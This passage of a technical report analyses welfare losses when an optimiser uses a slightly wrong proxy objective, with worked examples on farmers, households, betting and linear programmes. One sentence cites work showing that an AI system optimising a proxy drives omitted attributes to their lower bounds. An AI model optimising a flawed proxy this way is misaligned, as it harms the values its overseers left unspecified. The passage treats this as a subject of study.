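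so d is at most eL/c and the loss is at most e²L²/c, whether or not a constraint binds. Welfare need not be smooth or concave, and the constraints matter only in that x* and z both satisfy them.

If the household that divides a budget of 1 between two equally important goods uses a weight of 0.55 on x instead of 0.5, the error is 0.05(ln x − ln y). Along the budget line, c is 1, and between the two choices L is about 2.9. The bound on the loss is therefore about 0.02, four times the actual loss of 0.005. This factor is typical because, when welfare is quadratic and the error has a constant slope, the choice moves half as far as the bound permits. The logarithm's slope grows without limit near zero, though, so L is not finite for errors about goods that the household hardly buys.

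At a corner, welfare falls at least in proportion to the distance. If it falls by at least cd, then

cd ≤ u(x*) − u(z) ≤ eLd.

When eL is less than c, both inequalities can hold only if d is zero, so the optimiser chooses x* and loses nothing. Optimisation theorists, who usually minimise a function rather than maximise it, call such a point a sharp minimum.

Quadratic growth is a standard assumption in the theory of perturbed optimisation, and Bonnans and Shapiro (2000) give a textbook treatment in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis*. The condition compares the optimum only with feasible choices, and usually only with nearby ones, as in *Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations* (2016). In *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition*, Wachsmuth (2022) proves the same bound on distance for an error with a constant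 slope. The proof takes a few lines and holds for any closed convex feasible set. It assumes growth only near the optimum, so the error must be small enough to keep the new choice there, and the result guarantees only a nearby local optimum of the proxy.

An error in the objective can still move the choice to a distant site where welfare is nearly as high. Suppose welfare at a site 10 km from the best hospital site is only 0.01 lower. The loss cannot exceed eLd, so an error with a slope below 0.001 per km cannot move the choice there. A slightly steeper error can, and the loss is then the full 0.01.

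The proof above works unchanged when several optima tie exactly, provided x* is the optimum nearest to z and the growth condition is based on the distance to that optimum. *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization* (2024) uses such a condition and cites a 1995 result by Li that it always holds when the cost is convex and piecewise quadratic.

Knowing the constraints matters more than knowing the objective. Suppose an optimiser maximises −x² − (y − 1)² subject to y ≤ x² and y ≤ t. If t is really 0, the best choice is (0, 0). An optimiser that uses t = 0.0001 instead chooses (0.01, 0.0001) or its mirror image, which is about a hundred times as far from the optimum as the error in t. Quadratic growth holds at the optimum, but the proof doesn't apply because the new choice is outside the true feasible set. In convex quadratic problems with linear constraints,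 under regularity conditions, the solution moves at most in proportion to a joint change in the linear part of the objective and the constraint limits. *Lispchitz modulus of the argmin mapping in convex quadratic optimization* (2025) studies how far it moves.

The proofs also assume that the proxy has a best choice, which can fail when the choice is a function. In Wachsmuth's example, the optimiser picks a number t and a function v on the interval from 0 to 1, with values between −t and t. The cost rises with t² and with the size of v's running total, but falls with the size of v. Setting both t and v to zero is best, and quadratic growth holds there. But if we add a small reward ht for larger t, no best choice exists, because switching v between t and −t ever faster keeps lowering the cost. The loss is still second-order, because an optimiser that sets t to h and switches v fast enough gets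 arbitrarily close to the proxy cost's lower limit, with a true cost of only about h²/2.

### The threshold at a corner

When a is 1.5 and the farmer leaves an amount d of the field unplanted, welfare falls by 0.5d + d²/2, which is at least 0.5d. So c is 0.5, the same as the multiplier. If she understates a by e, the error in her objective is −ex, and L is 1. She therefore plants the whole field as long as e is at most 0.5.

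Beyond that, she plants 1.5 − e and loses (e² − 0.25)/2. At e = 1.5 she plants nothing. The last column of the table below shows the loss from the same error for a farmer with unlimited land, whose optimum is interior.

| a understated by | Planted, with a field of 1 | Loss, with a field of 1 | Loss, with unlimited land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.00505 | 0.13005 |
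| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |

Just past the threshold, the loss grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate of 0.5, because welfare has a non-zero gradient at the boundary. This is the first-order loss expected from the common argument, but it begins only after an error of 0.5 and always stays below the interior loss of e²/2. Beyond the threshold, both farmers plant 1.5 − e and get the same welfare. The one with the limited field loses 0.125 less because her maximum welfare was 1, whereas the other's was 1.125. If she overstates a instead, she plants the whole field and loses nothing, however large the error.

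With several variables, the threshold depends on the direction in which welfare falls most slowly. In Osborne's example, the corner (1.5, 2.5) is the feasible point closest to the target (3.5, 6.5). If welfare is minus the squared distance to the target, it falls by at least 2.83 per unit moved away from the corner along one edge and 1.26 along the other. Misplacing the target by a distance d gives the proxy an error with slope 2d, so the optimiser still chooses the corner if d is less than 0.63, whichever direction the target is misplaced in.

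The farmer's advantage over her neighbour with unlimited land is an instance of a general result. Suppose the feasible set is convex, the curvature of welfare is at least k in every direction, and the error has a constant slope eL. The proxy then has the same curvature as welfare, so the proxy value of z exceeds that of x* by at least kd²/2. Adding this to the first inequality of the proof gives

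u(x*) − u(z) ≤ eLd − kd²/2 ≤ e²L²/(2k).

The bound on the right equals the loss at an interior optimum when welfare is quadratic with curvature k. Under these conditions, a binding constraint can reduce the loss from an error in the objective but cannot raise it above that bound.

Many boundary optima are corners in some directions but not in others. In the household's problem, suppose the optimiser undervalues both goods by 0.9 per unit. The proxy still rises with spending, at a rate of 0.1, and the undervaluation is the same however the budget is divided, so the household spends everything, divides it correctly and loses nothing. In general, when one smooth constraint binds, an error perpendicular to the boundary causes no loss until it exceeds the gradient of welfare. An error along the boundary moves the choice and causes a loss that depends on how welfare curves there.

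### Flat optima and curved edges

The two growth conditions are special cases of a family. Suppose welfare falls by at least cdᵖ, where p is greater than 1. Then cdᵖ ≤ eLd, which gives

d ≤ (eL/c)^(1/(p−1)) and loss ≤ (eL)^(p/(p−1)) / c^(1/(p−1)).

The bound on the loss has order p/(p − 1) in the error. The order is 2 for quadratic growth, rises without limit as p approaches 1, and falls towards 1 as p grows. In the next table, welfare is exactly −dᵖ/p and the added error has a constant slope of 0.01.

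| Growth order p | Distance moved | Loss | Fall in the loss if the error is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none to lose |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100-fold |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.00033 | 32-fold |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.00054 | 22-fold |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.00060 | 13-fold |

Errors in the objective cause larger losses when the optimum is flat, but execution errors cause smaller ones. If a contractor misses the target by 0.01, the loss is 0.01 when p is 1 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ when p is 4.

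When welfare is nearly flat along an edge, the size of the gradient doesn't affect the loss from moving along it. Suppose welfare is Gy − x⁴/4 and the constraint is y ≤ 0, so the multiplier is G. If the proxy adds an error of 0.001x, the optimiser stays on the edge but moves 0.1 along it, which lowers welfare by 0.000025 whether G is 1 or 1,000. With −x²/2 in place of −x⁴/4, the loss would be fifty times smaller.

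When the edge is curved, the gradient affects the loss, because moving along the edge also moves the choice up or down the gradient. Suppose a boat has fuel for 1 km and its owner wants to get as far north as possible. Welfare is the distance north, which is linear, but the boundary of the feasible set is a circle. If the navigator wrongly values each kilometre east as much as 0.1 km north, the boat ends up about 100 metres too far east and about 5 metres short of the northernmost point it could reach. Halving the error would reduce the shortfall to about a quarter.

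In symbols, the relevant curvature is that of the Lagrangian, the function u − λg that combines welfare with the constraint. For a small move s along the edge, the loss is approximately

½ sᵀ(−∇²u + λ∇²g)s,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. For the boat, g is the squared distance from the starting point, the limit is 1 and λ is 1/2. The constraint then contributes a curvature of 1, and the usual formula for the loss, the squared slope of the error divided by twice the curvature, gives 0.005. If welfare rose twice as fast to the north and the navigator's error stayed the same, λ would double and the loss would halve. A steeper gradient at the boundary can therefore make errors in the objective cheaper.

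If the edge is straight and welfare is linear, this curvature is zero and quadratic growth fails along the edge. An edge that bends the other way subtracts curvature. Suppose the boat should anchor as close as possible to a wreck but must stay outside a circular zone with a radius of 1 km, whose centre is 0.1 km from the wreck. Welfare falls by half the squared distance to the wreck, so its own curvature is 1. The multiplier contributes −0.9, which leaves 0.1. If the chart shows the wreck 0.01 km to one side, the loss is about 0.0005, ten times what it would be without the zone. The constraint can increase the loss from the same error here because the feasible set is not convex.

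For some problems, these formulas give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. *No-Gap Second-Order Conditions via a Directional Curvature Functional* (2017) covers control problems with "bang-bang" solutions, in which the control is always at one of its limits. Under the paper's assumptions, quadratic growth holds exactly when the curvature of the objective plus a curvature term for the feasible set is positive in every critical direction, meaning every direction in which the first-order conditions don't settle whether the point is optimal.

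### Constraints with a multiplier of zero

When a is exactly 1, the limit on the farmer's field has a multiplier of zero, so the quadratic bound applies rather than the bound for corners. If she understates a by e, she plants 1 − e and loses e²/2, as at an interior optimum. If she overstates it, she still plants the whole field and loses nothing.

A tiny positive multiplier gives almost the same result as a multiplier of zero. With a = 1.01, an understatement of up to 0.01 causes no loss, and an understatement of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.00495, compared with 0.005 when a = 1. The loss therefore depends less on whether the multiplier is exactly zero than on how large it is relative to the error.

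Suppose the farmer again estimates a from 100 measurements, with a standard error of 0.02. At a = 1 her average loss is half what it is at a = 0.5, because only underestimates hurt her. At a = 1.5, where her losses were large when she had to estimate the size of the field, she would lose nothing unless her estimate were more than 25 standard errors too low.

Higbee's *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) builds a statistical method on the quadratic case. A policymaker runs an experiment in two waves, estimates the effects of policies, and chooses the best policy that satisfies her constraints. His approximation keeps the non-zero gradient at the constrained optimum, but the loss still shrinks like 1/n as the number of participants n grows, while the estimation errors shrink like 1/√n. He assumes, among other things, that the Lagrangian has positive curvature in the relevant directions,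 which excludes problems where welfare is linear in the policy.

For almost every value of the unknown parameters, each constraint either clearly binds or clearly does not, and with enough data the policymaker knows which. Higbee focuses on the exceptional points where a constraint holds with equality and has a zero multiplier, because in a finite sample the policymaker may be unable to tell whether a constraint binds. In his large-sample approximation, constraints with positive multipliers become equalities, so the policy moves only along those edges. Constraints with zero multipliers remain inequalities, like the edge of the farmer's field at a = 1.

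Higbee applied the method to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. The policymaker divides a fixed budget among four subsidies, for boys and girls in primary and secondary school, to maximise the share of children who complete secondary school. No subsidy can be negative. Higbee simulated cases near points where all the money goes to one group, even though an extra peso would do as much good if it went to any other group. At these points the whole budget is spent, but the constraints that stop the other three subsidies from being negative have zero multipliers.

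With 500 or 1,000 children in each wave, redesigning the second wave reduced the expected loss by 50–70% compared with repeating the original design. Higbee estimates that graduation rates would be about 1.5 percentage points higher as a result. With 250 children the gain was smaller, because the first wave provided noisier information for choosing the best design. The redesigned experiments worked better because they concentrated on the estimates that could change the decision. Higbee notes that a policymaker may not want to spend her experimental budget learning about changes that are infeasible or almost certainly harmful.

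### Proxies that are close in value but not in slope

All these bounds assume a limit on how fast the error can change from one choice to the next. If "slightly wrong" means only that the proxy's value is within e of true welfare at every feasible choice, the error may change abruptly between nearby choices. The only guarantee is then the bound from the start of the report, a loss of at most 2e. That bound is linear in e, and an interior optimum doesn't improve it.

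Suppose the farmer's true a is 0.5, so her best choice is to plant half the field, and her proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01. Let the proxy be 0.01 too low everywhere except for a narrow bump at 0.699, where it is 0.01 too high. The proxy is 0.115 at 0.5 and 0.1152 at the top of the bump, so she plants 0.699 of the field and loses 0.0198, close to the maximum of 0.02. If the error had instead risen evenly from −0.01 at 0.5 to 0.01 at 0.7, a slope of 0.1, she would have planted 0.6 and lost only 0.005.

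At the boundary optimum with a = 1.5, a bump of the same height can also cause a loss of nearly 0.02, but it moves the choice by less than 0.04 instead of 0.2. For jagged errors, then, whether the optimum is interior or on the boundary affects how far the choice can move but not the worst possible loss.

The quadratic and linear bounds are consistent because they describe different ways of making an error smaller. If the bump stays at 0.699 and its height shrinks, it soon becomes too low to attract the farmer, and her loss drops to zero. To keep the loss near 2e, the bump has to move towards the peak as it shrinks. At e = 0.0001, for example, it has to be within 0.02 of the peak. As the bump moves closer, the slope of the error shrinks only in proportion to √e, so the quadratic bound on the loss is proportional to e.

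A bound on the welfare loss still limits the displacement d. If welfare falls by at least cdᵖ and the loss is at most 2e, then d is at most (2e/c)^(1/p), which is proportional to √e for quadratic growth (p = 2). In *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, Attouch and Wets similarly prove that in well-conditioned problems the displacement is at most proportional to some power of the distance between the true and perturbed problems.

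Whether a proxy's error is smooth or jagged depends largely on how it was built. A wrong weight in a simple formula produces a smooth error, since similar choices get nearly the same error. Testing a thousand similar options separately produces a jagged one, since each measurement has its own noise. Picking the highest-scoring option then favours options whose noise happened to be positive. The distinction also matters in disputes about whether slightly wrong values lead to very bad outcomes, because "slightly wrong" could mean that the proxy's slopes are nearly right, that its scores are nearly right for every choice, or that its scores are nearly right only for familiar choices.

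Statistical theory has both kinds of bound for the same problem. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions, such as how much stock to order, that depend on a model fitted to n observations. The decisions range over an open set, so no constraint binds. One of the paper's bounds limits the estimation error for all possible parameters at once and gives an excess loss of order 1/√n. An expansion around the solution gives a loss of order 1/n for a method that fits the model by minimising the cost of the resulting decisions. With 10,000 observations and equal constants, the second bound would be a hundred times smaller.

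The faster rate can disappear when a persistent error moves the decision away from the optimum. Elmachtoub and colleagues show this for a second method, which first fits the model by maximum likelihood and then optimises. If no version of the model is correct, the method can converge to a decision where the cost has a nonzero slope. Further estimation errors then change the cost by amounts of order 1/√n.

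The farmer's problem has the same property. Suppose she has unlimited land and always understates a by 0.2, which gives her a loss of 0.02. Understating it by another 0.01 adds 0.00205 to her loss, 41 times the loss from an error of 0.01 alone. An error of 0.01 in the other direction reduces her loss by 0.00195. If the two are equally likely, the extra error adds only 0.00005 to her average loss, though it makes her results much more variable. The quadratic bound applies to the total error in the objective, so a small addition to a large error can have a first-order effect even where no constraint binds.

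## Small weights on things of no value

At a corner, an error in the objective causes no loss as long as the error's slope stays below the rate at which welfare falls as the choice moves away from the corner. But the slope of a logarithm grows without limit near zero. If an optimiser's objective has such a slope, even a tiny weight on something worthless moves the choice off the corner, and the loss can be proportional to the weight or larger.

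Suppose a household divides a budget of 1 between goods x and y, which each cost 1 per unit, and only y does it any good. The best plan spends everything on y. This is a corner, because every feasible move leaves the household with less y. The optimiser should maximise v(y), but it gives x a small weight e and maximises

v(y) + e·v(x),

where v is a concave function with marginal value v′(c) = c^(−s). The number s is the function's relative curvature: if the amount of a good rises by 1%, its marginal value falls by about s%. The function itself is ln c when s = 1 and c^(1−s)/(1−s) otherwise. Economists who study risk call s the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

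The optimiser divides the budget so that a little more spending would add the same amount to its objective on either good:

e·x^(−s) = y^(−s), so x/y = e^(1/s).

When e is small, the wasted share of the budget is therefore about e^(1/s). The marginal value of y is 1 when the household spends everything on it, so the loss is also about e^(1/s).

| s | Share wasted, e = 0.01 | Loss, e = 0.01 | Share wasted, e = 0.0001 | Loss, e = 0.0001 |
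|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.000001% | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.00995 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.43 | 9.1% | 0.11 |

The loss is quadratic in the weight e when s = 1/2 and linear when s = 1. When s = 2 it is exactly √e, so making the weight a hundred times smaller makes the loss only ten times smaller.

At a smooth interior optimum, more curvature reduces the loss from an error in the objective, but here it increases the loss. Suppose e is 0.01 and the household has already spent 1% of its budget on x. To the optimiser, another unit of spending on x is worth 0.1 if s = 1/2, 1 if s = 1, and 100 if s = 2, while another unit of spending on y is worth about 1 whatever s is. So the optimiser has already bought too much x if s = 1/2, but will buy much more if s = 2. With more curvature, the marginal value of x falls faster as x grows,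 but it is also much higher near zero, and the small weight has to offset that.

The waste grows with the number of worthless goods. With s = 1 and a hundred such goods, each with a weight of 0.01, the optimiser spends half the budget on them. With s = 2, it spends half the budget on them when there are only ten.

The allocation rule is known from the theory of betting. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, consider a gambler who stakes all her money on a horse race and values her winnings by a power function. At equal odds, her best stake on each horse is proportional to p^(1/(1−β)), where p is the horse's chance of winning and 1 − β is the curvature s. *Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information* (2021) restates their theorem with risk aversion R in place of 1 − β. The orders of loss for a worthless good, and for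 an omitted good below, are original calculations from this rule.

With unequal odds, the rule implies that the effect of prices on the waste depends on s. If the worthless good costs 100 times as much per unit and s = 2, the optimiser spends half the budget on it instead of 9%, because it buys some x at almost any price. If s = 1/2, the higher price cuts the wasted share from one ten-thousandth to one millionth. If s = 1, the price makes no difference.

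Bleuler and colleagues also describe the extremes. When s is zero, the gambler puts everything on one horse, and the optimiser would likewise buy no x at any weight below 1. When s is positive, she bets on every horse that has any chance of winning. As s grows without limit, she ignores the probabilities and, at equal odds, bets equally on every horse. In the household's problem, the optimiser would then waste half the budget however small e was.

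### Why the zero-loss proof fails

The zero-loss proof works only if the slope of the error is bounded. Here the error is e·v(x), and its slope, e·x^(−s), grows without bound as x approaches zero, so no weight is small enough to meet the condition.

For s below 1, the general ceiling on the loss still applies, because the error lies between 0 and e/(1 − s) at every feasible choice. The loss is therefore at most e/(1 − s). With s = 1/2 and e = 0.01 this gives 0.02, far above the actual loss of 0.0001. For s of 1 or more, v(0) is minus infinity, so the proxy's error at the best plan is infinite even when the mistaken weight is small, and the optimiser ranks that plan below every plan that buys some of both goods.

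If the marginal value of x at zero is finite, the optimiser again buys no x until the weight on it passes a threshold. Suppose true welfare is ln y and the optimiser adds e·ln(1 + x/k) instead of e·ln x. At x = 0, the marginal value of the added term is e/k. With e = 0.01 and k = 0.05 this is 0.2, while the marginal value of y is 1, so the optimiser buys no x and the household loses nothing. It starts to buy x only when e exceeds k. At e = 0.06 it spends 0.9% of the budget on x, compared with 5.7% with e·ln x.

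The constant k acts like a stock of x that the household already owns. If k is much smaller than e, it gives little protection: with k = 0.001 and e = 0.01, the optimiser still wastes 0.9% of the budget. If the optimiser values x at e·v(x + k), the threshold is k^s, so more curvature (a higher s) lowers it. With k = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 when s = 1 and 0.0025 when s = 2, where a weight of 0.01 wastes 4.5% of the budget.

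*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on deciding whose preferences to collect when aligning AI systems with many people, uses an offset of this kind. It adds a constant ε to each person's utility and raises the result to a power ρ, which corresponds to a curvature of 1 − ρ. The paper shows that as curvature increases, protecting the people with the lowest utility eventually outweighs any differences in the weights. The proof requires only that every weight be positive, so with enough curvature, someone the designer included by mistake could determine the choice despite a tiny weight and the offset.

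### Leaving out a good that matters a little

Now suppose that x does have some value. True welfare is v(y) + w·v(x) for a small weight w, but the optimiser gives x no weight and spends everything on y. For s below 1, the loss is

[(1 + w^(1/s))^s − 1]/(1 − s), or about s·w^(1/s)/(1 − s).

This loss has the same order as the loss from a worthless good, but its coefficient grows without limit as s approaches 1. With w = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 when s = 1/2, 0.054 when s = 0.9 and 0.95 when s = 0.99. When s is 1 or more, the loss is infinite because having no x is infinitely bad.

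Using even a very small positive weight keeps the loss finite. The next table shows the loss when the true weight is 0.01.

| Weight that the optimiser uses | Loss, s = 0.5 | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | no limit | no limit |

With logarithmic utility, a weight ten thousand times too small causes a loss of only 0.082, because the logarithm falls slowly. With s = 2, the same mistake causes a loss of 9.8.

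A planner who isn't sure whether x has any value should use its average weight, since expected welfare depends on the weight only through its average. If the weight has a one-in-ten chance of being 0.01 and is otherwise zero, she should use 0.001. With s = 2, she then spends 3% of the budget on x, even though it is probably worthless. An optimiser whose proxy omits x will spend nothing on it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), optimising a proxy that always rises with the attributes it includes drives the omitted attributes to their lower bounds.

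### Wrong beliefs in betting

With logarithmic utility, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, gives the loss from both a worthless good and an omitted one. For any number of goods with true weights wᵢ and working weights w′ᵢ, each set adding up to 1, the loss is

Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/w′ᵢ).

If the optimiser spends a share q on a worthless good and divides the rest correctly, the formula gives −ln(1 − q), which is roughly q when q is small. If it spends nothing on a good with a positive weight, that good's term is infinite.

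The quadratic approximation to this formula fails near the boundary. Suppose that with two goods the true weight of x is 0.0001 and the optimiser uses 0.0101. The approximation gives a loss of 0.5, but the exact loss is 0.0096, close to the error of 0.01. The loss is therefore roughly linear in the error when a good's true weight is small compared with the error, even if the good has some value.

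Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives unreliable advance news of results over a private wire and reinvests all his winnings. Kelly derived the rule that this gambler should bet in proportion to the probabilities. If the track takes no cut, the rule holds whatever the odds. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) points out that the gambler in Kelly's original problem knows the true probabilities, so he never incurs the loss from misjudging them.

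Bleuler and colleagues separate the long-run growth rate of a gambler's wealth into three terms. The first depends on how generous the odds are overall. The second is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those implied by the odds, and it adds to growth. The third is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the gambler's stakes, and it reduces growth in every race. When the odds are fair overall, her wealth grows in the long run only if her stakes are closer to the true probabilities than the bookmaker's odds are.

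A gambler who always stakes 1% of her wealth on a horse that cannot win has, after 100 races, 37% of the wealth she would otherwise have had. If the horse instead wins 1% of races, a gambler who stakes everything on the other horses is ruined the first time it wins. Her chance of having any money left after 100 races is also 37%.

When the track does take a cut, the gambler keeps some cash and bets on a horse only if she thinks its chance of winning is above a threshold. For example, in a race between two horses, the track might pay 1.8 for each unit staked on the winner. The second horse cannot win, but the gambler gives it a 1% chance. By Kelly's formula, she stakes 97.75% of her wealth on the first horse, nothing on the second, and keeps 2.25% in cash. When the first horse wins, she has 1.782 times her original wealth, 1% less than if she had staked everything on it. In a race without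 a cut, she would also have ended up 1% poorer, by staking 1% on the second horse. With the cut, the threshold stops her from making that bet, but she still loses 1% because she holds cash to protect herself against the same impossible result.

### When marginal value is really unbounded

Infinite marginal value at zero is one of the Inada conditions, which the economist Ken-Ichi Inada introduced in 1963. Economists often assume it because it rules out solutions in which people consume or invest nothing.

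The assumption is reasonable for capital that someone reinvests, because a gambler who has lost everything cannot recover. Kelly stressed that the logarithm in his problem comes from reinvestment rather than from how the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

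Bacterial populations compound in the same way. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) describes a model in which growing cells double in each generation without antibiotics but die in a generation with them. Dormant cells survive both but don't multiply. If antibiotics appear in 1% of generations, the population grows fastest in the long run with 2% of its cells dormant. A population with no dormant cells grows fastest on average over a single generation but is certain to die out eventually. If antibiotics never appear, keeping 2% of cells dormant slows growth by only about 1% per generation.

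Unbounded marginal value is unrealistic for most individual goods. Households buy none of most things on sale, but they would buy some of each if its marginal value at zero were infinite. In *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, Bhat (2007) models choices in which people use some but not all of the available options, such as leisure activities or types of vehicle. In one version, the value of each good is γψ ln(x/γ + 1), which has the same form as e·ln(1 + x/k). The parameter ψ is the marginal value at zero, and a positive γ allows people to buy none of the good.

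A physical objection also applies when the good is a raw material. Baumgärtner (2004), in *The Inada Conditions for Material Resource Inputs Reconsidered*, shows that conservation of mass limits how much extra output a unit of material can yield. A production function in which the first gram of a metal is infinitely productive therefore violates conservation of mass.

The case for the assumption is stronger when the good is a person's total consumption, since nobody can live on nothing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, makes human welfare logarithmic in consumption. But even then, the behavior of utility near zero can dominate the results. In climate economics, the "dismal theorem" implies that if marginal value is unbounded and extreme outcomes are sufficiently probable, people today should give up almost any amount of consumption to reduce a small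 risk of catastrophe. Utility functions with a finite slope at zero can avoid this conclusion, but choosing one means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

The loss from omitting a good depends on the good's true marginal value near zero, which is often finite, whereas with a worthless good the unbounded slope exists only in the proxy. A designer who chose a logarithm for convenience can therefore cause a first-order loss even if no good truly has unbounded marginal value. She can prevent it by adding an offset that is large enough relative to the mistaken weight.

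## Linear objectives: jumps between corners

A logarithmic term with a mistaken weight makes an optimiser spend a little on things it should ignore. Under a linear objective, the optimiser instead puts everything into the option with the highest score, so an error in the scores either changes nothing or moves the whole budget.

Suppose a planner divides a budget of 1 between two projects. Each unit spent on the first is worth 1, and each unit spent on the second is worth 1 − g, where g > 0, so she should spend everything on the first. If she overvalues the second by e per unit and e is below g, she still spends everything on the first and loses nothing. Once e exceeds g, she moves the whole budget to the second project and loses g. If g is 0.05, an overvaluation of 0.049 causes no loss, while overvaluations of 0.051 and 0.5 both cause a loss of 0.05.

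The farmer with the limited field also had a threshold, but just past it she left only a little land unplanted, because the value of planting varied with the area. In the planner's problem, the second project looks just as attractive for the last unit of budget as for the first, so just past the threshold she moves the whole budget. An error about the budget has no threshold. If the planner spends only 0.99, she loses 0.01, whatever the gap.

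With more options, the feasible set is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides such as a polygon or a cube. A linear objective has an optimum at one of the polytope's vertices, or corners. From any other point, it is possible to move both ways along some line without leaving the set, and a linear function cannot fall in both directions.

As an error grows, the choice can jump several times. Suppose three projects are worth 1, 0.98 and 0.9 per unit, and the planner overvalues the second by e and the third by 3e. She stays with the first project until e reaches 0.02, then switches to the second and loses 0.02 per unit. When e reaches 0.04, she switches to the third and loses 0.1 per unit. The loss rises in steps but never exceeds 3e, the largest difference between her errors about any two projects.

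Operations researchers see this pattern when they optimise an objective that contains predicted numbers, as when a delivery firm predicts travel times and a solver finds the quickest routes. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) measure a prediction by its regret, which is the true objective value of the resulting decision minus the lowest attainable value. Doubling every predicted travel time leaves the regret unchanged, but a tiny change in one prediction can make it jump. When the predictions make several decisions look equally good, Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the solver picks the worst of them. If they assumed it picked the best, a model that predicted a travel time of zero for every route would have zero regret.

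In one example, a driver chooses between two roads using 20 past observations of each road's cost and one variable, x, that helps predict the costs. The costs curve with x, but the model is a straight line for each road. The lines that fit the costs best cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the slower road for a range of x. Another pair of lines lies far from the data but still leads the driver to the faster road in all 20 observations. Any pair does this if the lines cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 and the slower road's line is on top on each side.

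### The worst case and the average

If the planner overvalues the second project by e, she loses most when the first project is better by just under e. She then picks the second and loses almost e. But she may face many pairs of projects, with different gaps in value. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error changes her choice in a share e of cases. Her average loss in those cases is e/2, so her average loss over all cases is e²/2.

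| Overvaluation e | Share of problems where the choice changes | Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

The worst-case loss is linear in the error and the average loss is quadratic, even though every one of these problems has its optimum on the boundary. The average loss is the same as the farmer's at her interior optimum, for a similar reason. The farmer's choice moved smoothly with her error, and although the planner's choice jumps in each problem, the average share of the budget she gives to the wrong project is e, which also rises smoothly.

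Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* that the average loss is quadratic for any polytope, under conditions that most smoothly varying collections of problems meet. They treat each problem's true costs as a point in space and divide the space into cells by which vertex is best. Two cells share a wall when an edge of the polytope joins their vertices, and those two vertices tie on the wall.

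An error of size e can change the choice only if the true costs lie within a distance of order e from a wall. If the problems are spread smoothly, only a share of order e lie that close. The two vertices nearly tie there, so the loss from choosing the wrong one is of order e. Multiplying the share by this loss gives an expected loss of order e². Only a share of order e² of problems lie that close to a place where three or more cells meet, and they add a loss of order e³, which is negligible when e is small.

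The expected loss is e²/2 times what Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues call the curvature. To calculate the curvature, they multiply three quantities at each point of a wall and add up the results over all the walls. The quantities are the density of problems at that point, the length of the edge between the two vertices (how far the decision jumps), and the square of the error's component perpendicular to the wall. Only the perpendicular component matters because an error parallel to the wall moves no problem across it.

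When there are two projects and the planner overvalues the second by e, the curvature is the density of gaps near zero. If the gaps lie between 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, the density is ten times as high, and a small error causes an average loss of 5e² instead of e²/2.

The theorem assumes that the true costs and the error are bounded, and that the density of problems and the error change at a limited rate from one problem to the next. It covers only the loss that better predictions from the same information could have avoided.

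*Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) studies a different loss, which remains even when the objective is right on average. In one example, a buyer can take up to one unit of something whose net cost is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 1. If she has to decide before learning the cost, she should buy the full unit, at an average cost of −0.5. If she learned the cost first, she would buy only when it was negative, and her average cost would be about −0.67. The difference of 0.17 is the value of perfect information, which Aldridge calls regret. It does not come from any error in the buyer's objective.

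Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested the quadratic law on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, with two million random cost vectors and nine error sizes from 1/2 down to 1/512. A quadratic loss has a slope of 2 on a log-log plot, and they measured slopes from 1.980 to 2.016. The fit was worse for large errors, as they expected. At the smallest error, the simulated coefficient of e² differed from the formula's by 0.84% to 2.75%.

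They also used Californian electricity prices to plan a day's trading for a battery. The battery holds 4 MWh and loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging.

The battery experiment shows why the direction of an error matters. It used two kinds of random price error with the same total variance. The first raises or lowers all 24 hourly prices together by $1.88 per MWh. The second raises evening prices by $3.04 and lowers early-morning prices by $2.53, or does the reverse. Because of energy losses, a battery that charges in the morning and discharges in the evening must buy about 1.11 MWh for each MWh it sells. The first error therefore changes its apparent profit per MWh sold by about $0.20, and the second by about $5.84.

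When Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues used the curvature to decide where to run more price simulations, they assigned most of the simulations to the second kind of error. Average regret was 30.8% lower than with an equal split.

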